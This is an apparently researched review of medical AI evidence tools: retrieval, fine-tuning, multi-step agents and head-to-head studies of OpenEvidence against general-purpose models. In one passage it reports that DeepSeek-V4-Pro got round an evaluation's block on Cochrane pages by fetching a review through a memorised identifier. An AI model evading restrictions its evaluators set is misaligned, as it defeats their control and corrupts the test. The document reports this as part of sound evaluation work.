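| | Updating | Traceability | Main costs | Privacy risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retrieval | Add or remove documents | Readers can open the passages | Maintaining the corpus; longer input for every question | Private documents in the store |
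| Fine-tuning | Train and test again | No source for knowledge in the weights | Writing examples; training; retesting | Private details in the training data |
| Both | Change documents quickly; retrain for new tasks | Passages are visible, but the weights also shape the answer | Both sets of costs | Both risks |
| Fine-tuned retriever | Add documents; recompute all vectors after retraining | Same as retrieval | Question–passage pairs; training | Private details in the store or training data |

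Fine-tuning no longer takes much computing time. Each training run in the Mayo Clinic study took 30 to 45 minutes, and Pingua and colleagues needed 1.25 to 3.25 hours per model. The retriever that Arzideh and colleagues trained took about eight days on one high-end processor, but it can then run on an ordinary hospital server. The greater burden may be expert time, since someone has to write or check the examples and retest the model after each update.

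Retrieval makes each question take longer to answer and can make it more expensive. Sultana and colleagues ran 1,273 exam questions through Med42 in 95 seconds without retrieval and 844 seconds with their most accurate set-up, which also rewrote each question and reranked the passages. Even the slower run took less than a second per question. Providers of large commercial models usually charge by the token, and the Mayo Clinic system could add about 41,000 tokens of passages to a single question.

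Privacy depends on where the system runs and what data it uses. A hospital can run a small fine-tuned model or a retrieval system on its own computers, so patient information never leaves the building. If the hospital later has to delete a patient's record, it can remove it from a document store, but it can't easily remove what a model learned from it. This problem is less common with published research, most of which contains no identifiable patient data. The sensitive part is then the doctor's question, which may describe a patient and may go to an outside provider under any of these designs.

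### How far the results carry over to research summaries

The four main studies tested models on exam questions, advice after surgery, general health questions and hospital records. None required a model to weigh conflicting trials, report how certain the evidence was or recognise that no study had measured an outcome.

Buskila's result is the least applicable to summarising clinical evidence, because a model can often answer exam questions without new documents but needs the studies to summarise recent research. The finding that retrieval spoiled almost as many answers as it corrected is more relevant, because an evidence tool can also retrieve passages that don't fit the question.

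For research summaries, it is more useful to ask whether fine-tuning helps a model that already has retrieval. The postoperative results are weak evidence that it might, because the difference was only six questions and the answers only had to match one set of patient instructions. In MedEvidence, models with general medical training often handled full papers much worse than their base models did, which is a reason for caution.

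A direct test would put the same clinical questions to four versions of one current model, including some questions whose answers changed after the model's training ended. Experts would then grade the conclusions, the stated certainty and the citations. On the stroke question, for example, they could check whether fine-tuning made the model more likely to include a warning that a search had found only the 2015 review.

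## What do agents that search and check in several steps add?

Agents can follow up on what a first search finds, and they can record where each number came from. In a radiology test, a multi-step method helped small and medium-sized models much more than the largest ones. In a 2026 test of AI systems on systematic review tasks, the biggest losses often came after the search, when the systems had to choose studies, extract details and judge what the evidence showed.

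### One question, several steps

*Benchmarking and Error Analysis of Deep Search and Deep Research LLM Agents* (2026) reduces a research agent to three actions: search the web, fetch a page, and stop. The agent keeps searching and fetching until it decides that it has enough, then writes a report from the pages it has collected. Systems built for medical evidence often add calculation and checking. For the stroke question, one might work like this:

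1. It splits the question into parts: whether closing the opening prevents further strokes, what harm the procedure causes, and which patients the trials enrolled.
2. It searches and finds the 2015 review.
3. It reads the review and notes the date and the three studies behind it.
4. It searches again for trials published since 2015.
5. It extracts the number of patients and strokes in each group of each trial.
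6. It runs a short program to pool the results.
7. It drafts an answer, reopens each cited source, and corrects or removes any claim that the source does not support.

If a single retrieval pass returns the 2015 review and nothing newer, the system may detect that the review is old but cannot search again. An agent can, but its extra steps also add risks. It may stop too early, pool trials that measured different things, or delete a correct claim.

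### Multi-step search in radiology

*Multi-step retrieval and reasoning improves radiology question answering with large language models* tested 25 models on 104 multiple-choice questions. In the multi-step method, one model condenses the question into key terms. A supervisor module assigns each answer option to a research module, which searches the radiology reference site Radiopaedia and refines the search if needed. GPT-4o-mini then writes a report on the evidence for and against each option. The tested model reads the report and picks an answer.

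The researchers compared this with no retrieval and with a single online search. These averages are calculated from the number of questions each model answered correctly:

| Models | No retrieval | One search | Multi-step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 smallest | 52% | 57% | 64% |
| 7 mid-sized | 71% | 72% | 78% |
| 6 largest | 80% | 80% | 83% |
| 4 medically fine-tuned | 67% | 67% | 75% |
| All 25 | 67% | 69% | 75% |

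The fine-tuned models (two MedGemma and two Med42) benefited only from the multi-step version. On a second set of 65 exam questions, the average score for all 25 models rose from 81% to 88%, but the gain for the fine-tuned models was not statistically significant. The gain for the largest models was not significant on either set.

All 25 models read the same reports, which other models had prepared. The study therefore shows how much a prepared report helps its reader, but provides little evidence of how well each model would work as an agent. A radiologist also improved from 51% to 68% with the reports, though having already answered the questions once may have helped. The answer options also gave the system a list of things to look up, which a doctor's question rarely provides.

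The same radiologist judged the retrieved material relevant, with nothing incorrect or off topic, for only 48 of the 104 questions. On those 48, the models' average accuracy rose from 68% to 81%. On the other 56, it rose only from about 66% to 70%, as calculated from the published averages. The average time per question rose from 54 seconds to 324.

### Finding and choosing studies

Liu, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Do AI chatbots find what experts would?*, put questions from 20 new Cochrane reviews to three chatbots with web search: ChatGPT (GPT-5.5), Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. They used the ordinary chat mode, asked for individual studies and told the chatbots not to use reviews. They asked each chatbot every question four times as a patient, four times as a clinician and four times as a researcher, and collected 720 answers.

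On average, an answer cited 39.2% of the studies that the Cochrane reviewers had included. ChatGPT cited 63.1%, Claude 37.0% and Gemini 17.3%. Much of this gap is due to how many studies each model listed. ChatGPT named about 16 per answer, Claude 12 and Gemini 4, while the reviews included 22 on average. The share cited was 42.8% when the user posed as a researcher, 38.6% as a clinician and 36.1% as a patient. The lists also changed when the researchers repeated a question, and 74.2% of the included studies appeared in at least one of the 720 answers.

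The odds that at least one chatbot answer cited a trial rose by 50% with each doubling of the trial's size. Larger trials usually carry more weight in a pooled result, so missing small trials may do less damage than missing trials at random. For a rare disease, though, there may only be small trials.

Only 23 of more than 7,000 citations matched no real publication, and all 23 came from Claude. In the 2024 test of general-purpose models answering from memory, researchers could not find a quarter to a half of the citations.

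When a study is missing from a chatbot's answer, the chatbot may have never found it, or found it and left it out. Xie, Su and colleagues (2026) separated these cases in *MetaSyn* by using a fixed corpus of 140,585 article records. They tested systems on 86 published meta-analyses, reviews that pool the results of several studies. Each system had to list the studies that belonged in the meta-analysis and state a conclusion.

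Finding the right studies was easier than getting language models to list them in a report. A search model trained for the task placed 91.7% of the right studies among its top 200 results. But when language models read those 200 titles and abstracts in one pass and wrote a report, the best listed only 51.2% of the right studies, and GPT-5.4 listed 48.4%. When Xie and colleagues gave GPT-5.4 only the right studies, it still listed just 48.0% of them. Some of these omissions may reflect a tendency to name a few representative studies instead of all of them, but a better search would not fix this.

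Agents running on the same GPT-5.4 listed even fewer:

| Set-up with GPT-5.4 | Right studies that it listed | Listed studies that were right | Report structure (1–5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| One pass over 200 abstracts | 48.4% | 76.5% | 2.65 |
| ProtoMA (screens each abstract) | 39.3% | 62.9% | 3.95 |
| GPT-Researcher (repeated searches) | 30.3% | 76.7% | 4.07 |
| Open Deep Research (repeated searches) | 27.2% | 75.6% | 3.92 |

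The two agents that ran repeated searches retrieved far fewer articles, an average of 47 for GPT-Researcher and 36 for Open Deep Research, partly because their searches kept returning the same ones. When Xie and colleagues put the right studies at the top of every set of search results, GPT-Researcher listed 48.8% of them, about the same as the one-pass system. The agents' reports were better organised, at least by a rough automated score, and a reader could easily take that as a sign that they were complete.

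### Extracting data and tracing it to the source

*SciLitBench* (Zabaleta and Lin, 2026) tested 22 open models on a single review, from screening to data extraction. The review was about using AI to automate literature reviews, so the results may not fully apply to clinical questions.

Writing explicit inclusion and exclusion criteria into the prompt raised the average screening score by 28.8%. A panel of models that voted on each abstract caught every relevant paper in the test set and spared the reviewers about 90% of the remaining records. These results differ from MetaSyn's partly because the panel was set to miss nothing, so only about 28% of the papers it selected were relevant. Another reason is that the screening question was mainly about a paper's topic. In a medical meta-analysis, a study may be ineligible because of its comparison group or length of follow-up, which the abstract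 may not make clear.

Extraction was much weaker. The best models got the publication year right 97% of the time, but recovered only 30% of the evaluation results and 25% of the limitations that human annotators had recorded. In a clinical review, missing the limitations would be serious because reviewers need them to rate how certain the evidence is.

Errors like these are easier to catch if each value can be traced to its source. EviSearch, the offline extraction system by Ahuja and colleagues, fills in a table of 133 items for each published trial of a type of prostate cancer. One agent reads the whole paper and another searches within it. A third extracts its own values before it sees theirs, then decides between them. Finally, a checker reads the cited page and works out its own answer before comparing it with the proposed one. A reviewer who clicks on a value sees the cited page with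 the number highlighted.

*ReviewPilot* (Xue, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) gives a reason for each screening decision and a quotation for each extracted value. It marks a value as "verified" if the quotation appears in the source paper, but Xue and colleagues acknowledge that this doesn't show that the quotation supports the value. For example, a trial's overall death rate could be marked as verified even if the question was about one treatment group. EviSearch's check is stricter, but the same model extracts and checks every value, so it may repeat a misreading.

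The gains in accuracy were modest. With the same underlying model, a single pass scored 89.0%, EviSearch's searching agent alone scored 92.3%, and the full system scored 91.7%. The full system is more useful for showing reviewers where to look than for raising accuracy. It flagged the 15.6% of cells where the agents disagreed or the check failed, and accuracy would reach 95.2% if a reviewer corrected every error in those cells. The published figures imply that about 40% of the errors were in flagged cells, another third were in cells that both extraction agents had left empty, and the remaining quarter or so passed every check.

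For ReviewPilot, the usual measure is F1, which combines precision (the share of a system's output that is right) and recall (the share of the right answers that it found):

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Compared with a single prompt to the same model, ReviewPilot raised F1 by 7 to 19 points out of 100 in screening, but by less than 2 in extraction. The share of extracted values that were correct and came with a quotation found in the paper rose from 53–56% to 70–71%. Xue and colleagues refined the system using scores on the same test data, so the gains may be smaller on a new review.

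### Drawing a conclusion and judging its certainty

Jung, Diniz and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Agents Synthesize Scientific Conclusions in Health?*, tested AI systems on the whole task, from a question to a written conclusion. They used 268 Cochrane reviews that were too recent for the eight main systems to have seen in training. An agent with web access could find the review and copy its conclusion, so they also ran a "clean-room" version that blocked Cochrane pages and anything published after the review. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, which they tested later, still got round the block by using an identifier it had memorised to request a review from another database.

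A language model scored each answer by splitting it into single facts and comparing each fact with the review's abstract and plain-language summary. Precision was the share of facts that the review supported, multiplied by one minus the share that it contradicted. Suppose an answer contains ten facts, of which the review supports five, contradicts one and does not mention four. Its precision is 0.5 × 0.9, or 0.45. If the answer covers half of the reviewers' conclusions, its recall is 0.5 and its F1 is 0.47.

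| F1 | No tools | With web tools | With web tools, clean-room |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 0.332 | 0.344 | 0.300 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.291 | 0.382 | 0.297 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.239 | 0.213 | 0.194 |
| o3-deep-research | not tested | 0.508 | 0.337 |

When the reviews were hidden, the three general-purpose models did essentially no better by searching than by answering from memory. Much of the benefit of web access had come from finding an existing review. Doctors would still want a tool to find a good review if there is one, but high scores on questions with published reviews are weak evidence of how well a model will answer questions that have none.

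The agents failed most often at synthesis. Jung and colleagues read 20 logs of the agents' work and found failures in drawing the conclusion in 18 of them, such as overstating the certainty of "very uncertain" evidence or giving an effect size that appeared in none of the sources. They found errors in searching or choosing sources in only six.

They also tested OpenEvidence without blocking anything. It scored 0.522, close to o3-deep-research, and 50.8% of its conclusions contained at least one fact that contradicted the Cochrane review.

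A true statement earned no credit if the review's summaries did not mention it, so an F1 of 0.337 does not mean that two-thirds of an answer was false. Human experts also agreed on only 69% of the precision labels. No independent experts attempted the same task, so there is no human score for comparison. Contradictions are harder to excuse than omissions, and between 45% and 84% of conclusions contained at least one contradiction, depending on the system and set-up, although some systems included more than 50 facts in an answer.

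### How errors build up

If a task has four steps and each succeeds 95% of the time, the chance that all four succeed is about 81% (0.95⁴), as long as the errors are independent. If the same hard questions cause the errors at every step, the figure could be as high as 95%. If no question causes more than one error, it is 80%.

Losses in the 2026 tests were much larger. In MetaSyn, ProtoMA's search found 79.3% of the right studies and its screening kept 49.0% of those, leaving about 39%. Zabaleta and Lin ran 1,000 papers through a multi-step pipeline using Llama 3.3-70B. Initial screening caught 97.6% of the relevant papers, but of the 33 papers that reached extraction, only four (12%) had every field extracted correctly. Extracting six independent fields with about 70% accuracy each would give the same result. Some of these errors would matter little to a doctor, since a wrong publication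 year or a small missing trial may not change the conclusion.

A checking step can reduce the build-up, but it can also introduce errors. Let *p* be a step's accuracy, *c* the share of errors that the checker corrects, and *f* the share of correct results that it spoils. The accuracy after checking is:

*p*(1 − *f*) + (1 − *p*)*c*

Take a step that is 95% accurate and a checker that corrects 80% of errors:

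| Correct results that the checker spoils | Accuracy of each step | All four steps correct |
|---|---|---|
| No checker | 95.0% | 81% |
| 0% | 99.0% | 96% |
| 2% | 97.1% | 89% |
| 5% | 94.3% | 79% |

The checker adds more errors than it fixes if it makes more than about 4.2% of correct results wrong. The limit is low because a 95% accurate step produces 19 correct results for every error.

Ahuja and colleagues saw this problem when they tried a version of EviSearch that deleted any value the checker could not reproduce. Of the deleted values, 53% had been correct. The final system keeps values the checker cannot reproduce and flags them for a person to review.

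### Better design, a stronger model or more computation?

Many comparisons of agents with simpler systems change several things at once. *SciExplore* (2026) found that commercial deep-research agents did better than models with ordinary search on scientific literature tasks, but the agents may also have run on different models. *DRBench Pro* (2026) kept the model the same and still found a gain of 11.67 percentage points from a different agent set-up on 24 non-medical cases. That set-up also had a larger search budget, which may explain part of the gain.

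The medical tests that kept the model the same gave mixed results. Searching within a paper beat a single pass in EviSearch, and ReviewPilot's written guidance helped with screening, but repeated searching shortened the lists of studies in MetaSyn. It also used more tokens. On a subset of 12 meta-analyses, GPT-Researcher listed 36.0% of the right studies using about 229,000 tokens per question, while the one-pass system listed 36.5% using about 95,000.

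More searching did not reliably help in the tests by Jung and colleagues either. With unrestricted web access, GPT-5.1 made 14 tool calls per question and gained 0.012 in F1, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 made nine and gained 0.091. In the clean-room version, o3-deep-research cost about 78 cents per question and scored 0.337, while the smaller o4-mini-deep-research cost 10 cents and scored 0.315.

Using a newer model raised the score more than web tools did for any of the three general-purpose models, even when those models could open the Cochrane reviews themselves. GPT-6.1 Sol scored 0.411 in the clean-room test, compared with 0.300 for GPT-5.1. Some of that gain may come from memory, because the newer model could have seen these reviews in training.

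## Do specialised clinical tools now beat general frontier models?

Specialised clinical tools beat general frontier models in some tests but not in others. In June 2026, one study ranked OpenEvidence below three leading general-purpose models, and another ranked it above three. A safety test published in July also favoured specialised tools. Its cases did not come from users of OpenEvidence or of a chatbot. However, no study has shown that retrieval or medical training is the reason either kind of system does better.

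### The NYU study

Vishwanath and colleagues, from NYU Langone Health in New York and the University of Texas at Austin, published their study in *Nature Medicine* on 12 June. They tested OpenEvidence and UpToDate Expert AI, the AI tool of a widely used clinical reference work. The questions were 500 from MedQA, 500 from HealthBench and 100 that NYU doctors had put to the hospital's internal version of GPT. Dennstädt, in *Medicine*, an article for the German technology site heise, gives the scores:

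| | Gemini 3.1 Pro | GPT-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.6 | OpenEvidence | UpToDate Expert AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedQA | 97.4% | 94.2% | 90.2% | 89.6% | 88.4% |
| HealthBench (out of 100) | 79.3 | 88.0 | 77.0 | 62.6 | 61.3 |
| Doctors' queries (1 to 4) | 3.62 | 3.54 | 3.52 | 3.24 | 3.17 |

Of 500 MedQA questions, Claude answered only three more correctly than OpenEvidence, while Gemini answered 39 more. The gaps on HealthBench were much larger.

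Three physicians from a group of 12 graded each answer to the doctors' queries for correctness, completeness, safety and clarity, without knowing which system had written it. The researchers also included Google's AI Overview, the summary that appears above search results, because doctors see it routinely. It scored 3.27, about the same as the two specialised tools. According to TechTarget's *General-purpose AI beats out specialized clinical AI in some assessments*, the general-purpose models did better on most individual queries as well as on average.

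Safety scores did not differ significantly between the systems. In their comments, though, the physicians often noted missing content in OpenEvidence's answers, including omissions that could affect safety, and found some of the answers hard to follow.

UpToDate Expert AI's low score may partly reflect how often it declined to answer. It declined 19% of the queries, compared with 1% to 3% for the general-purpose models. News reports on the study don't explain how the physicians scored these refusals. If every refusal had received the lowest mark, UpToDate's remaining answers would have averaged (3.17 − 0.19) / 0.81, or 3.68, about the same as Gemini's. That assumption is extreme, since a refusal would probably not get the lowest mark for safety.

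### The study with OpenEvidence's questions

*Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries* (Feng, Patel and colleagues, 2026) compared OpenEvidence with GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.8 on 620 questions that physicians had asked OpenEvidence during one week in June. A random sample of the questions includes "Management of pelvic inflammatory disease" and a question about whether semaglutide is associated with an eye disorder.

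The graders were 149 practising US physicians, who made 1,156 comparisons. Each saw questions from their own specialty, with two unlabelled answers side by side. They compared the answers on five dimensions, using a scale from "A is much better" through "about equal" to "B is much better". In the main analysis, they saw only the text of the answers, without citations. A separate group saw the citations too.

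The main measure was the win difference. For systems A and B, it is:

win difference = P(A preferred to B) − P(B preferred to A)

On accuracy, physicians preferred OpenEvidence to GPT-5.5 in 45.0% of comparisons, preferred GPT-5.5 in 14.7%, and rated the two about equal in 40.3%. The win difference is therefore 30.3 percentage points. If ties were split evenly, OpenEvidence would have won about 65% of the comparisons.

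A system's overall win difference is the average of its results against the other three systems. These are the figures from the main analysis, in percentage points:

| | OpenEvidence | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.8 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | +24.7 | −21.1 | −1.5 | −2.1 |
| Clinical utility | +29.6 | −19.4 | −13.7 | +3.5 |
| Source quality | +38.8 | −22.1 | −14.1 | −2.7 |
| Verifiability | +26.2 | −18.0 | −8.6 | +0.5 |
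| Completeness | +30.9 | −30.2 | −3.8 | +3.1 |

OpenEvidence led on every dimension, and its lead is very unlikely to be due to chance. But many of the physicians' preferences were mild. If only "much better" ratings count as wins, OpenEvidence's accuracy figure falls from 24.7 to 9.6. It also won outright on accuracy less than half the time against each model (45.0% against GPT-5.5, 40.6% against Gemini and 38.1% against Claude).

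A win difference also doesn't measure how good the answers are. If two answers contain the same dangerous mistake, a physician may rate them about equal, and the tie has no effect on either system's figure.

The figures for source quality and verifiability are harder to interpret, because graders in the main analysis could not see the citations and could judge sources only from what the text mentioned, such as the name of a guideline. The graders who did see citations favoured OpenEvidence even more strongly, with win differences of 59.3 for source quality and 59.7 for verifiability. Its sources may well have been better, but the citations could also have revealed which system wrote the answer.

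Answer length explains some of the results. GPT-5.5 wrote the shorter answer in 83.4% of its comparisons. Its win difference on accuracy was +2.1 when its answer was longer and −23.2 when it was shorter. OpenEvidence's win difference was positive in both cases, at +35.9 when longer and +17.2 when shorter. Brevity may therefore be much of the reason GPT-5.5 came last, but length does not explain why OpenEvidence came first.

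### Why the results differ

| | Vishwanath and colleagues | Feng and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Source of doctors' queries | NYU's internal GPT (100) | OpenEvidence (620) |
| General-purpose models | GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.8 |
| Specialised tools | OpenEvidence, UpToDate Expert AI | OpenEvidence |
| Entering queries into OpenEvidence | By hand | By software |
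| Web search for general-purpose models | News reports don't state | On |
| Physicians | 12, from one institution | 149, from 36 US states |
| Matched to questions by specialty | Not known | Yes |
| Grading of doctors' queries | Each answer scored alone | Two answers compared |
| Best on doctors' queries | Gemini 3.1 Pro | OpenEvidence |

Changes in the general-purpose models can't fully explain the disagreement, because both studies tested Gemini 3.1 Pro. It scored well above OpenEvidence in the NYU study but did worse than it in the other. OpenEvidence may have changed between the two studies. News reports don't give the dates of the NYU tests, but the researchers first submitted their paper in December 2025.

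The real queries in each study came from users of one kind of system, and that kind of system won. Doctors may bring different questions to different tools. In *Generalist Versus Specialist* (Spichak, 2026), Adam Rodman, a physician who directs AI programmes, says he uses OpenEvidence for simple lookups such as a drug dose and a general-purpose model for a second opinion on a tricky case. OpenEvidence has also had years to adapt its product to its users' questions.

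Another difference, according to Eric Oermann, the senior author of the NYU study, is that NYU doctors tended to ask GPT short questions, while the questions in the other study were far longer (Palmer, 2026, *Clinical chatbots are taking medicine by storm. Should doctors trust them?*, STAT News). The random sample of 20 questions that Feng and colleagues published doesn't fit that description well, since each is a single sentence or phrase and the longest has about 30 words.

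The source of the questions can't fully explain the disagreement either, because both studies also used OpenAI's HealthBench benchmark. In the NYU study, OpenEvidence scored about 14 points below the lowest-scoring general-purpose model on HealthBench. When Feng and colleagues had physicians compare answers to 187 HealthBench questions, OpenEvidence came first on all five dimensions, with a win difference of 14.1 on accuracy. Its lead was smaller than on its own users' questions, so the source does seem to matter. But the opposite results on HealthBench suggest that the grading method matters too, since the NYU study had a panel of three AI models grade the answers using HealthBench's criteria.

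Feng and colleagues argue that having a specialist compare answers directly is more accurate than scoring them against a fixed rubric, because a rubric's writers must decide in advance what makes an answer good. This is reasonable for questions with several defensible answers. But scoring against a rubric can reveal an important omission that a physician might miss when comparing two fluent answers in about two minutes.

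How the researchers collected the answers may also have affected the results. The NYU researchers entered every query into the specialised tools by hand because the companies did not give them access to an application programming interface (API), which lets software send questions automatically. Feng and colleagues had API access to OpenEvidence, and they note that copying answers from its website can cut text off or spoil the formatting. No one has shown that this happened at NYU, but it would help explain why physicians there complained of missing content when physicians in the other study rated OpenEvidence the most complete.

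### Objections to the NYU study

OpenEvidence's main objection was contamination, which occurs when a model's training data include test questions and answers. Kucharski reports in *Benchmark bickering* that the company fed common test questions to other models to show that those models recognised them. OpenEvidence's chief executive, Daniel Nadler, told Palmer that the study compared models trained on the answers with one whose makers had chosen to leave them out of its training data.

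This is a serious problem for MedQA, which has been public since 2020, and possibly for HealthBench, whose criteria are also public. It doesn't apply to the 100 doctors' queries, which were private. The company had other criticisms of those, including that the researchers had not explained how they selected them. UpToDate's owner, Wolters Kluwer, also objected that other researchers could not reproduce a test on an unpublished sample. The NYU researchers released their rubric and some sample questions but not the full set. Publishing the full set would have let others check the result, but also let developers train on the questions.

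Another objection concerns HealthBench's scoring criteria. OpenEvidence gave an example in which it scored 20% lower because it had not used a particular email header. The complaint is fair, since OpenEvidence is a tool for looking up evidence, but one example doesn't show how much of the 14-point gap came from such criteria. The test using doctors' queries may have had a related problem. Marzyeh Ghassemi, an MIT researcher who did not take part in the study, told Spichak that a holistic rating favours general-purpose models because they are more fluent and conversational.

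According to the published review record, which Kucharski checked, the peer reviewers had raised similar concerns. They warned that the benchmarks, the scoring and the models all came from the same institutions and methods. In response, the researchers added the doctors' queries to a submission that had originally used only MedQA and HealthBench. Those queries are the best evidence in the paper, and adding them late doesn't make them less valid.

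OpenEvidence also alleged "a massive undisclosed conflict of interest". It said that the researchers had asked for API access to power NYU's own medical AI, which it considered a competitor, and that the paper appeared after OpenEvidence refused. The company wrote to the journal's editors and called for a retraction and a public apology. Oermann replied that the team stood by its results and had disclosed relevant interests as the hospital's and journal's policies required. He declined to comment further.

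News reports don't give the date of the researchers' alleged request, so the timing can't settle the matter. NYU does have an interest in the subject, since its doctors use an internal GPT and the paper suggests that hospitals develop their own models. That interest is relevant when weighing the results, but the physicians who graded the answers to doctors' queries did not know which system had written each one.

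### OpenEvidence's part in the other study

OpenEvidence was much more directly involved in the study by Feng and colleagues. Three days after the NYU paper came out, the company asked them to run another comparison, and they published their results as a preprint less than two weeks later. OpenEvidence helped design the data collection, supplied the questions, emailed the physicians and paid those who took part.

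The researchers had no affiliation with the company. They fixed the analysis plan in advance, analysed the results without knowing which system was which, and released all the questions, answers and ratings. These measures protect against a biased analysis, but not against bias in who answered the survey or which questions it contained.

OpenEvidence invited 12,000 physicians, and 149 of them (1.2%) completed the evaluation. Physicians who like AI tools, or OpenEvidence in particular, may have been more willing to take part. If the invitation carried the company's name, participants could also have guessed that its product was one of the systems being evaluated.

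Feng and colleagues could partly test this concern because about half of the graders had no OpenEvidence account. Those physicians also preferred OpenEvidence's answers on accuracy, with a win difference of 22.6, compared with 33.8 among account holders. Familiarity with the product may therefore have raised its score, but was not the reason it led. Still, only 1.0% of the non-users invited completed the evaluation, so those who did may not be typical.

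The company drew 100 questions from each of 36 specialties, half with patient details and half without, so the sample also did not match the real mix of OpenEvidence's traffic. Another model lightly reworded the questions to protect privacy, and the researchers excluded follow-up questions. The sample covers a broad range of real questions, but the results don't measure how often OpenEvidence gives the better answer in daily use.

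### Can language models replace the physicians?

Feng and colleagues also had GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.8 judge the same pairs of answers. Like the physicians, these models generally rated OpenEvidence best. Because the models came from OpenEvidence's competitors, this is some evidence that it did not win only because the physicians were loyal to it.

The judges agreed much less with the physicians on the rest of the ranking. The researchers measured this with Kendall's tau, which compares two rankings pair by pair. Four systems form six pairs, so:

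tau = (pairs in the same order − pairs in the opposite order) / 6

A judge that orders five of the six pairs as the physicians did scores (5 − 1) / 6, or 0.67. A negative score means the judge reversed more pairs than it matched. Averaged over the five dimensions, Gemini scored 0.467, Claude 0.267 and GPT-5.5 −0.200. GPT-5.5 strongly favoured its own answers, especially on accuracy and clinical utility, where the physicians had ranked it last. The three judges combined still scored only −0.067.

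Tau gives every swap equal weight, which makes some disagreements look worse than they are. The physicians' accuracy figures for Claude and Gemini were almost the same (−1.5 and −2.1), but reversing only those two would lower a judge's tau from 1 to 0.67. The LLM judges also reported more extreme win differences than the physicians, so they can exaggerate a small lead even when they rank the systems correctly.

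The physicians did not agree closely with each other either. Their kappa, a measure of agreement beyond chance, was 0.23 to 0.38 out of 1 on four of the dimensions and only 0.09 on verifiability. Feng and colleagues call the higher values "moderate to high", but researchers more often call that range fair. Averages over hundreds of comparisons can still be reliable, but any one physician's preference is a weak guide to which answer is better.

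LLM judges do much better when they check an answer against a list of specific points. In *First, do NOHARM*, Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues (2025) used an LLM judge to decide whether each answer recommended particular clinical actions. Its kappa with physicians was 0.80, compared with 0.78 between physicians. The automated grader in *An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models* reached 0.86 against a majority vote of three physicians, while individual physicians averaged 0.81 against a similar reference. Agreement was lower for both the grader and the physicians on whether an answer had applied the evidence correctly to the patient.

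A judge can apply a checklist accurately even if the checklist rewards the wrong things, so these results don't resolve the complaint about HealthBench's criteria. Peter Bonis, the chief medical officer of UpToDate's owner, also told Palmer that LLM judges tend to reward "family resemblance", meaning answers like their own. GPT-5.5's preference for its own answers supports this view. But when Wu and colleagues compared several automated graders, those from Anthropic and Google still gave OpenAI's models the highest ratings, so the effect is not universal.

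### A test on neither side's home ground

The July 2026 update of Wu and colleagues' study is a comparison with less direct company involvement. They based 100 cases on real written consultations at Stanford, in which primary-care doctors asked specialists for advice, and made ten variations of each case by changing details that should not affect the advice. Specialists had rated thousands of possible actions in advance, and the automated grader checked each system's recommendations against those ratings.

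The researchers tested four specialised tools: OpenEvidence, Doximity Ask, Amboss and Glass Health. According to Palmer, these tools' answers could have caused severe harm in 2.9% to 5.4% of cases, compared with 8.9% to 24.6% for the general-purpose models. As a group, the specialised tools also outperformed the best models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google and the best open-weight model. Wu and colleagues found that irrelevant changes to a case lowered the specialised tools' scores less than those of the general-purpose models.

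Contamination is also less of a worry here. Wu and colleagues published 30% of the cases in June and kept the rest private. To see what cheating would look like, they trained one model on the public cases and gave another the answers in its prompt. Both scored nearly perfectly on the public cases but not on the private ones, and none of the tested systems showed this pattern.

That check would not detect a company that had studied the public cases and adjusted its product to give more thorough plans, because such a change would raise scores on private cases as well. No one has shown that any company did this. However, whenever the researchers had both results, the specialised tools scored higher through their APIs in May and June than they had in tests by hand in April and May. The product might have improved in the meantime, or the API might differ from the website. Either is another reason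 for caution about the NYU scores, which the researchers also obtained by hand.

The companies also chose whether to give access, and UpToDate Expert AI is missing from the main comparison. The results therefore apply to the four companies that gave access, not to specialised tools in general. The task in each case was to write a plan for a patient, not to summarise research. Wu and colleagues did not evaluate the citations, which are one of the main reasons doctors use these products.

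### Which specialised tool is best?

No study gives a clear answer. Lazarus (2026), in *A new medical AI study found the same flaw*, reports that Doximity Ask came first in the July safety test. Doximity publicised this result, but the differences among the four tools were not statistically significant. Nadler disputed Doximity's score and objected to letting an AI system take a "re-test". Wu and colleagues report that one system was being updated during manual testing and that its makers asked for a repeat. They give both sets of results.

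*Evaluating Eight Retrieval-Augmented Generation (RAG) Large Language Models’ Responses to Clinical Questions* (Krump, Blasingame and colleagues, 2026) compared OpenEvidence with seven other tools, including Consensus, Elicit and Scite. ChatGPT wrote 12 questions about treatment, causes of disease and prognosis. It then listed the medical concepts in all the answers, and the researchers sorted these into "must-have" and "nice-to-have". The tools did not differ significantly in how many of either kind they covered (p = 0.95 and p = 0.16), and no tool consistently included them all.

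With only 12 questions, the study could easily have missed a real difference. The list of concepts also came from the tools' own answers, so no tool could be marked down for a point that all eight had missed. Each tool left out something that another included, which is probably the most useful finding for a doctor.

The evidence-traceable benchmark, published in November, shows how a ranking can change within a single study. It tested eight general-purpose models and two medical systems, OpenEvidence and the Chinese model Baichuan-M4, on Chinese-language questions. Physicians had linked each medical point in the marking scheme to a passage in a guideline or another approved source.

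| Score out of 1 (rank among ten) | Baichuan-M4 | OpenEvidence |
|---|---|---|
| Cases that stated the question and supplied the facts | 0.658 (1st) | 0.363 (7th) |
| Real laboratory reports with no stated problem | 0.374 (2nd) | 0.447 (1st) |
| Overall | 0.563 (1st) | 0.449 (2nd) |

OpenEvidence ranked second overall, barely ahead of Kimi-K3, a general-purpose model that scored 0.446. The two medical systems ranked highest, but two are too few to represent a whole class of products. The researchers also used OpenEvidence through its website and most of the other models through APIs. Many criteria required the answer to name a source, usually a Chinese one, even though the prompt didn't ask for one. An American tool could therefore give correct advice from an equivalent international guideline and still lose points.

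### Newer models

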